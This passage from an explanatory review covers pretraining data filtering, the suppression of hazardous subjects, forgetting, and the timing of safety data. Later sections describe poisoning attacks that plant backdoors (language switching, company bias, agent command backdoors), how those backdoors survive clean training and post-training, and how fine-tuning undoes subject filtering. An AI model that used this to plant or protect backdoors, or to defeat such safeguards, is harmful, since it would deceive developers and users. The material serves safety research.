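The loss is visible in trained models. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting tweets in African American English, Reddit posts and 4chan posts than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which did better on Wikipedia articles and computer code. FineWeb-Edu also contains relatively more about education and history than FineWeb does, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel, so a rare fact about a small hotel is less likely to survive than an equally rare fact about a medieval battle. This preference for certain topics is less explicit than it would be in a filter aimed at one subject.

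Quality filters can remove a larger share of genuine technical writing than of imitations of it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 0.3% of real documentation from seven open-source projects, but 13.0% of the erroneous text written in the same style. In both cases, its rules removed text because of its format.

Before the current classifiers existed, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined filters that used Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text, and argued that any such choice involves a judgment about whose language is good. Developers could still avoid that choice at the time by not using a quality classifier. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists several large collections made without one, including RefinedWeb, whose developers focused on stricter deduplication instead.

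### Training without a filter

If developers stopped filtering, all these distortions would disappear, and with enough computing power the models might also be better. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, varying the training length from a short run to many epochs, and compared the best results. The last column of the table applies the 1/f limit.

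| Filter | Tokens kept | Largest possible enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 2.0 |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 2.2 |
| English only | 28.2% | 3.5 |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 7.7 |
| Full DCLM-baseline pipeline | 2.1% | 48 |

Filtering helped in short runs, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones. They were tested on how well they predicted three collections of relatively clean text, so training on junk had helped them predict clean text. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of catching up when trained on the unfiltered sample.

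The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may be too few for a fair test. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-baseline, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. This made small models worse, but a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as real ones. The researchers suggest that a large model can learn to tell junk from ordinary text and still learn something from the junk, such as which words tend to occur together.

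The larger the corpus, the more computing power a model trained on unfiltered data needs to overtake one trained on filtered data. A model with a billion parameters did so after about one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten epochs on 10 billion. Extending the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw collection, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would beat the RefinedWeb rules at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest known training runs. The estimate extends a trend measured on at most 10 billion tokens by a factor of 24,000, and it concerns only the RefinedWeb rules, which are much looser than DCLM's full pipeline. The team expects filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited.

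Dropping the filter would bring every enrichment factor for rare text to 1. With the number of training tokens fixed, text that the filter had disfavored would gain share at the expense of text that it had favored. Documents in African American Language would have about 30 times the share that they have in FineWeb-Edu. A page certain to pass the full DCLM pipeline would lose the most, because the model would train on it only 1/48 as often.

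Facts on such a page might then become too rare for a model to learn. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model would have to be about 29 times as large to learn a fact 48 times as rare. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that only larger models benefit from unfiltered data, although they measured average prediction error and did not test rare facts.

Dropping the rule-based and language filters would let through about 18 times as many planted comments, but also most of the pages that filtering now removes. In the Olmo 3 comparison above, the comments' share of documents would therefore rise by only about a third. The number of different poisoned pages would grow much more than the number of times the model trains on a poisoned page.

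Wrong information is the exception to the rule that more data helps, as Mohri and colleagues acknowledge. A large model may be able to set shuffled words aside, but a false statement in an ordinary sentence looks just like a true one. They analyze this with a simple model that answers a question by a weighted vote of the training documents most similar to it. If a fraction p of those documents give the right answer, the fraction after filtering is

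p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × w/c)

where w is the pass rate of wrong documents and c is the pass rate of right ones. Filtering improves the answer only if w is smaller than c.

Suppose 80% of the pages on some question are correct. If the filter kept 11.2% of the correct pages, the rate measured for ordinary English pages, and 42.6% of the wrong ones, the rate measured for the deliberately erroneous text, it would reduce the share of correct pages from 80% to 51%. The two rates come from different kinds of page, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a filter that doesn't select for accuracy can make a model less accurate.

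Raw web pages seem to be mostly right on well-covered subjects. Mohri and colleagues had a language model judge Common Crawl pages that shared keywords with exam questions. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the balance was similar or better in the other three subjects they checked. But if only five pages cover a fact, three wrong pages would be a majority, and the error would remain with or without an ordinary quality filter.

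## Does filtering out a subject stop a model from learning it?

A quality filter selects pages by how they are written, so its effect on any one subject is accidental. Targeted filtering removes documents on a chosen subject, regardless of quality. Developers use it mainly against knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. OpenAI filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" out of the pretraining data for a model with downloadable parameters, according to documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Companies publish few details, so most of the evidence comes from research models. In these experiments, models learned far less about the removed subject, even though the filters probably missed thousands of documents about it. The models could still use information about the subject when it appeared in the prompt.

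### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter aimed at one subject:

recall = documents on the subject that the filter removes / all documents on the subject

precision = documents on the subject that the filter removes / all documents that the filter removes

Low recall leaves the subject in the training data, and low precision wastes other text. The subject's pass rate is 1 − recall, so if the filter removes a fraction f of the corpus,

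enrichment factor = (1 − recall) / (1 − f)

If a filter removes 95% of the text on a subject and 8% of the corpus overall, the subject's share of the corpus falls to 0.05/0.92, or about 5%, of what it was.

A filter's precision depends on how common the subject is. Suppose 100,000 documents out of 10 million are about the subject, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of everything else. It removes 95,000 documents on the subject and 495,000 others, so its precision is 16%. On a test set where half the documents are about the subject, the same filter would have a precision of 95%.

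### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. They measured that knowledge indirectly, with harmless public exam questions. Their filter first flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. A classifier then examines only the flagged documents. Most documents never reach the classifier, so building and running the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

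On labeled test documents, the keyword list had 98% recall and 44% precision. About a third of the test documents concerned the subject, so precision on ordinary web text was probably much lower. The list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and adding the classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 reduced that to 0.94%.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were a midtraining stage that added scientific papers and instructions. In that stage, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. The list and classifier together removed 4.96%, because the team set a very low cutoff to avoid missing anything. The table shows the results. Guessing would score 25% on either test of the removed subject.

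| Filter | Removed subject, multiple choice | Removed subject, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the options were hidden and the researchers compared the probability each model gave to each answer separately. The models did better when they could see all the options, perhaps because exam options contain hints, although the researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models' higher general averages come mostly from one reading test and may be due to chance, since there was only one model per filter.

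To test whether filtering had a lasting effect, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it over all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best existing post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

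Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The equivalent loss in the multiple-choice column above is 42% to 50%. Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff that caused no significant drop on other tests, and a stricter one might have removed more of the model's knowledge of these weapons.

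They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters. A large model with written instructions did best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. The keyword list's 98% recall could be an overestimate for the same reason, since most of its test documents on the subject were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them.

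### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a document about gardening contains two sentences about infections, a document filter has to keep both sentences or remove the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small for tests of real hazards.

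A small classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides. The training software then either leaves the medical tokens visible as context but ignores the model's predictions of them, or replaces them with a placeholder. The second method, called removal, suppressed medical knowledge more.

Medical text was widespread in FineWeb-Edu, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. At least 59% of all documents therefore contained some medical text but passed the document filter. Across a range of cutoffs, token filtering damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

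Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. In compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would. For document filtering, the equivalent is an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

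Both slowdowns grew with model size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

### What the missed documents teach

If a corpus has 100,000 documents on a subject, a filter with 95% recall leaves 5,000. About 250 documents were enough to teach a model a backdoor at every model size tested. If learning a subject were similar, 5,000 would be plenty, and the filter would need 99.75% recall to leave only 250. If learning depends instead on the subject's share of the corpus, the filter has made each fact about 20 times rarer. The exponent from the biography experiments implies that a model would then have to be about 13 times as large to learn the same facts.

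Counting all 5,000 documents together is misleading, because they don't all teach the same thing. If the filter misses documents at random, a fact stated in c documents survives in at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95^c

If a filter misses 5% of documents at random, the chance that at least one document containing a fact survives is 5% for a fact in one document, 40% for a fact in ten and 99.4% for a fact in 100. Even the fact in 100 documents would remain in only about five. In practice, misses aren't random, because a classifier tends to miss documents unlike its training examples. A fact that people mostly discuss in slang or in passing may survive in nearly every document that mentions it.

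The results from *Deep Ignorance* count against a backdoor-like threshold for a whole subject. If the classifier flagged roughly the right share of documents, 0.94%, then about 3.9 million of the 410 million pretraining documents were on the subject. With 98% recall, some 70,000 of them would have remained after filtering, yet the models did no better than chance with the options hidden. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be hundreds of times too high for the true number to be 250. There could still be a threshold for each separate fact, whether in count or share.

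Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which neither account predicts. Their largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so with similar recall the filter missed about 30 times as many medical tokens. If only the count of missed tokens mattered, filtering should have become less effective. If only their share of the training data and the model's capacity mattered, larger filtered models should have begun to catch up with unfiltered ones, since larger models can learn rarer facts. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models that learn from very few examples.

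A simple calculation gives some idea of how much the missed text taught. Suppose a filter misses a fraction m of medical tokens, and the model learns as much from them as an unfiltered compute-optimal model would from the same number. The filtered model would then match an unfiltered run with m times the text and m² times the compute, so

slowdown = 1/m²

A slowdown of 30 implies that m is 18%, which is plausible for a document filter given how much medical text it leaves in other documents. A slowdown of 7,000 implies that m is 1.2%, but the token classifier's F1 score of 0.89 suggests that it missed about 11%. The model may have learned less than usual from the missed tokens because removal left them in sentences full of gaps. The formula also leaves something out, because it gives the same slowdown at every model size, but the actual slowdown varied with size.

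When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further increases had less and less effect. A lower cutoff can compensate for a poor classifier by raising recall, but it discards more useful text, and only a larger model can make up some of that loss.

Filtering seems less effective at stopping a model from learning a language than from learning facts. GPT-2's developers tried to train it only on English, but it still learned some basic French from stray phrases. French sentences share the same grammar, so even a little leftover French repeats the same patterns many times, much like the documents used to plant a backdoor.

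A model might also infer the filtered-out content from the remaining data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe images after training on a collection from which a filter had removed every image it flagged. The paper attributes this to the models combining parts of safe images. It gives little weight to filter errors because a majority of labelers called only 1.0% of the 7.85 million remaining images unsafe, but that is about 78,500 images, so errors may have contributed more than the percentage suggests.

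### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach accepts that some documents will have the wrong label. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for the unwanted subject and deleted that part after training. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | What happens in training |
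|---|---|
| Labeled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved parameters change |
| Confidently labeled as other subjects | The software switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them |
| Everything else, including missed documents | Training proceeds normally |

A missed document can also change parameters outside the reserved set. But once the reserved parameters hold knowledge of the subject, they respond most strongly to text about it, so most of the learning from missed documents happens there too. Measurements of the size of the parameter changes supported this explanation.

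The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove Spanish. The researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabeled text therefore had less than 1% of the effect it would have had with ordinary filtering, measured in equivalent tokens. The fraction that leaked into the rest of the model shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If a constant number of documents were enough to have an effect, missed documents would instead become harder to tolerate as models and their training sets grew.

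The second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic. The method removed more biology than either of two filters, one that dropped biology articles and one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environment. It also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting 5% to 6% of the computation. The models in both tests are tiny by commercial standards, and biology made up 3.7% of the text, probably far more than a dangerous subject would.

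### How fast further training restores the subject

Anyone who can download a model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance to such training over 305 million tokens, but a newer result seems to conflict with theirs. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of FineWeb-Edu. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data then needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

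The difference probably comes from what each study measured. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages and tested them on research papers. Training on a few papers can teach a model the style and format of the rest, which lowers its loss without teaching it much medicine, and the unfiltered model had no such training. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by using Wikipedia articles throughout. Their model trained with biology filtered out needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, more than half of the roughly 137 million that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models answered questions, where style helps less.

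Glarou and Jaggi also tried using the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model assign those documents a lower probability. The table compares this with filtering alone for models with one billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting the right answers to exam questions.

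| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and negative examples | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Negative examples raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, but that is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more, and suggest that the real obstacle would be finding good training text. The developers of the exam questions and accompanying papers used in *Deep Ignorance* had spent over $200,000 on their project. O'Brien later worried on the forum LessWrong that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture", and wrote that filtering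 is insufficient for models that anyone can download.

### Lost neighboring knowledge

Filtering out a subject can make a model worse at related subjects. In the table above, all three methods hurt biology more than they hurt general subjects. Token filtering hurt biology more than document filtering did, but the damage relative to the effect on medicine was about the same for both. Negative examples did much less damage to biology relative to their effect on medicine. In Chen and colleagues' work, the main drawback of strict filtering was worse performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

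Some of this loss is unavoidable, because biology articles help a model learn about medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing only biology articles made the model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It became slightly better at predicting articles on culture and history, because they made up a larger share of its training.

A more precise filter would reduce the damage but cannot help a doctor who needs the removed knowledge. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. With selective gradient masking, a developer can get two versions from a single training run by keeping the reserved parameters for trusted users and deleting them for everyone else.

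### Answers supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed subject. Filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself.

They reply that a person with the same search tool could read the text directly, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a readable abstract, but less so if the model can combine many technical sources and explain them to a beginner, which the test did not measure.

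A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering made up for weaknesses that each had alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A developer could also train the filtered model to decline questions on the subject, though a model not trained on the subject might fail to recognize it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only had to distinguish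 familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make it refuse questions about infections but answer those about the brain.

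## Does it matter when rare data is seen, and does later training erase it?

A rare text that gets past the filters can still have no effect on the finished model, because every later training step changes the parameters that store what the model learned from it. The effect of text inserted only in the first quarter of a run can disappear by the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter can have more effect than the same number of copies spread over the whole run. Post-training then removes some planted behaviors almost completely and barely affects others.

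### How a model forgets

Each training step fits the model to the current batch, even if that makes it worse at something it learned earlier. The model retains common patterns because they recur in later batches, but it may never see a rare document again.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting test questions into the training data and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar questions left out. In one run, each inserted question appeared up to 144 times early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, which then trained only on other text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions. After about 12.5 billion, five times the compute-optimal amount for its size, it no longer did better on them, even on those that had appeared 144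 times.

The advantage disappeared completely only when the later text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. A model trained with many passes over a small corpus may therefore retain more of its early training.

Forgetting also occurs in larger models. The team added four copies of every question from four tests to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary training, 87% of that gain was gone. If the decline was exponential, the gain fell to 37% of its starting value in about 12,000 steps. Hubble's runs lasted 48,000 and 238,500 steps, so forgetting at a similar rate could explain why memorization in those runs depended partly on a text's share of the data. The comparison is rough because the two projects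 used different models and training settings.

Part of the cause is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ. The fraction of an earlier update that remains at the end of training is the product of these factors over all the later steps:

fraction remaining = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … ≈ e^(−λ × sum of later learning rates)

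With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this formula implies, and forgot to some extent even without weight decay, so they treat the formula as a minimum estimate of forgetting. By that estimate, the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo model has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They did not test whether either model had forgotten this early data.

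### Why a constant count can hide forgetting

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model has 5.9 times as many parameters as the 1-billion-parameter version, and it took about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same proportion. If this relation holds generally, every model in an experiment that follows the Chinchilla rule has the same opportunity to forget, because the rule also increases training tokens in proportion to model size. A fixed number of exposures could then have a similar effect at every size, even though they make up a smaller share of the data for larger models.

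Bordt and colleagues found roughly this pattern in compute-optimal runs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate each model was on inserted questions than on questions left out.

| Parameters | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 | 14.7 |
| 350 million | 11.0 | 25.2 |
| 774 million | 15.6 | 32.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 |

Each question's share of the training data fell about 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the accuracy gain rose and then leveled off. More clean text did reduce the gain when model size was fixed at 124 million parameters. Twelve copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 points in a run of twice the compute-optimal length, but had no measurable effect in a run of 15 times the compute-optimal length.

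The main backdoor experiment, in which 250 documents were enough at every model size, used the same compute-optimal design. Extra runs with half and double the data suggest that backdoors are less sensitive to the amount of clean text than test questions are, but those runs went only to 40 tokens per parameter, while a run of 15 times the compute-optimal length has 300. Bordt and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to private information, because a model may forget random strings and other unique identifiers at a different rate.

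### Hubble's timing runs

To test timing, the Hubble project trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Wei and colleagues inserted the usual passages, biographies and test questions only during one half or one quarter of each run. A text with 16 copies appeared about every 750 steps within a quarter, compared with every 3,000 steps when its copies were spread over the whole run.

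The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training then trained for 36,000 steps without them, and by the end it had not memorized them. Checkpoints saved during training show that models can forget the texts once the exposures stop. The model that saw the texts only in the last quarter memorized and reproduced more of them than the model that saw them throughout.

This seems to conflict with Bordt and colleagues' finding that gains were largest for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. But their questions were scattered at random over whole runs, so few would have had all their copies near the end. In Hubble's last-quarter run, all the exposures were recent, yet for most texts they were still hundreds of steps apart. Spacing and recency may both strengthen memorization.

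Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. A developer who can identify a private address would do better to delete it, so the advice is more useful for text the model should learn from but not recite, such as copyrighted books. However, a model may forget rare facts from early training along with the wording. The researchers also describe their tests as lower bounds, so text that seems forgotten might still be recoverable by a stronger method.

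### Why developers save chosen data for the end

Developers use the same effect to make models retain information. *ReMiT* (2026) describes midtraining as a shift to higher-quality data while the learning rate falls rapidly to near zero.

The weight-decay formula may explain why this combination works. An update's influence on the finished model is roughly its learning rate multiplied by the fraction of the update that remains. Early updates are large but have had a long time to fade. Updates from the very last steps have not faded, but they are small because the learning rate is so low by then. Data seen just before or early in the learning-rate decline gets a fairly high learning rate, and little of its effect fades afterwards.

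Kotha and Liang (2026) measured the benefit for a small source in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target data (math, code or instructions) and ordinary web text for the rest. The target data makes up 0.1% of the total if the model sees each token once, though they also tuned the number of repetitions. They expressed each improvement in terms of target data, so an improvement of 2 means that the older method would have needed twice as much of it to get the same result.

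For math, lowering the learning rate over only the last tenth of training had the same effect as lowering it gradually throughout with 28 times as much target data. The table compares other choices. The first column of figures compares a final phase of pretraining with separate fine-tuning, which restarts the learning-rate schedule. The last two columns show further improvements on that final phase.

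| Target data | Final phase instead of fine-tuning | Web text mixed into the final phase | Best schedule, with some target data earlier if that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 9.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Math | 6.37 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.77 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

For math and instructions, the models therefore learned more when some of the target data came earlier than when all of it was saved for the end. Mixing ordinary web text back into the final phase also helped, even though it lowered the target data's share of that phase. This mixing helped most when the model had seen no target data earlier.

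Kotha and Liang found a smaller benefit in a full-sized model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl. Mixing in general text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2%.

The best share of specialized data also depends on when midtraining starts. The 2025 paper *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* varied the starting point from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into pretraining and the share of specialized data from 10% to 80%. For code, a high share helped when midtraining began early but did harm when it began late, apparently because the model needs time to adapt to a large change in its data.

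These results make the choice of pages for midtraining especially important. If a page scores well enough to appear again in Olmo 3's midtraining, the model sees it an extra time, late in training, and the page makes up a larger share of the data in that phase. Rare pages that the quality classifier scores low are left out, and the model may already have forgotten them by then.

### When to introduce safety data

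If late data has the most influence, a developer might save examples of safe behavior for the end of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested several points at which to start adding safety data, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some versions, they also tagged harmful text with a special marker.

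Three models started training on this data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and continued until the end. Before then, they trained only on text that was already safe. A fourth model trained only on that safe text throughout, which is similar to filtering out everything harmful.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Fine-tuning on harmless math problems can weaken safety training, and the model that started at 20% held up best after it. The earliest start worked best with another generation method, which uses the harmful-text marker to discard risky continuations. That method needs the model to link the marker reliably to harmful content, and an early start gives it more time to learn that link.

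Starting the safety mix earlier also gives a model more safety data. A model that gets the mix from the beginning trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for one that gets it from 60% of the way through training. But the model with the most safety data was not the safest under ordinary generation, so quantity alone can't explain the results. Recency can't explain them either, because all three models trained on the data until the end. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, but they have not tested this.

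Starting early did not obviously reduce ability. Average scores on seven standard tests were 37.2% for the model with the earliest start, 36.7% for the start at 20%, 35.6% for the start at 60% and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. On trivia questions, the model with the earliest start scored 12.7% and the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, perhaps because the rewritten pages kept facts that were missing from the safe text.

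### Clean pretraining after a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also tested whether clean training removes a backdoor. Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time in the half-trained Pythia model, the researchers trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the planted examples were distributed among the training batches. With one distribution, the backdoor faded faster at first than with another but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so its initial rate of decline did not predict how long it would last. Souly and colleagues compared only three distributions and don't draw a general rule from them.

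In the run that trained a late Pythia checkpoint on five planted batches and then 995 clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each clean step lowers the rate less than the one before, and the drop between steps 10 and 100 is about as large as the drop between steps 100 and 1,000.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Right after training on the planted batches, the model sometimes switched to German when it saw a phrase that only resembled the trigger. During clean training it soon stopped, but the real trigger still worked fairly often. A little clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

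These tests were short compared with a full training run. 1,700 steps is just over 2% of the roughly 72,000 steps Pythia had left at the halfway point. The OLMo model took 25,000 steps to lose most of its advantage on test questions. The backdoor might have disappeared or leveled off over a similar period, but the experiments can't show which.

In the main experiment, planted text appeared throughout training without long gaps. The 250 documents were scattered over about 124,000 steps for the largest model, so it trained on one every 500 steps on average. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies when exposure continues until the end of training. If the same 250 documents appeared only in the first quarter of training, they might have no effect on the finished model, as happened with Hubble's passages.

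### Planted examples first, last or shuffled

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the planted examples placed before, after or randomly among the harmless instructions. Random placement was the most effective.

With a constant learning rate, 100 planted examples were enough when they came last, but 20 were not. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, planting examples at the end failed because the updates had become too small. For the same reason, data that arrives at the very end of midtraining has little effect.

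The results are less clear when the planted examples came first. The researchers say in one passage that 20 were enough to plant the backdoor, but elsewhere they call this order mostly ineffective. The difference may be due to how much clean training followed. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero regardless of how many planted examples the model had seen.

Earlier clean fine-tuning also seemed to make the backdoor harder to plant. When the planted examples came at the end of the dataset, the model needed fewer of them in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The finding differs from their pretraining result, in which Pythia checkpoints learned the language switch equally fast regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on.

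### What survives post-training

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but that text shows the model how to behave as an assistant. Yiming Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of whether planted behavior survives post-training in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. Backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

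One likely reason is that safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counter the second kind of backdoor. Ordinary post-training has no examples of how to respond to a gibberish trigger.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of directly opposing examples on their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, with or without prior general instruction tuning. Both sets are much smaller than the 100,000 harmless instructions that removed the Llama backdoor. The models and behaviors differ, but a few relevant examples may do more than many unrelated ones.

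In the HalfLife project, Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favored one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data to measure how much of the preference survived. The table shows the results when the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Shifts are in percentage points relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size, and the last column is the second shift divided by the first.

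| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The planted text had a similar effect on every model before fine-tuning, but the larger models kept much less of that effect afterward. The amount of planted text hardly mattered for the largest model after fine-tuning, with a shift of 2.3 points at a share of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%. The test used 20 new sentence pairs for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

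Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their command-running agents. At the same 0.1% share, the backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 92.7% in the largest (4 billion). With a weaker trigger, it rose from 2.1% to 10.5%. Almost all of the change during post-training came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned the format of agent requests and the backdoor became visible. For the stronger trigger in the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

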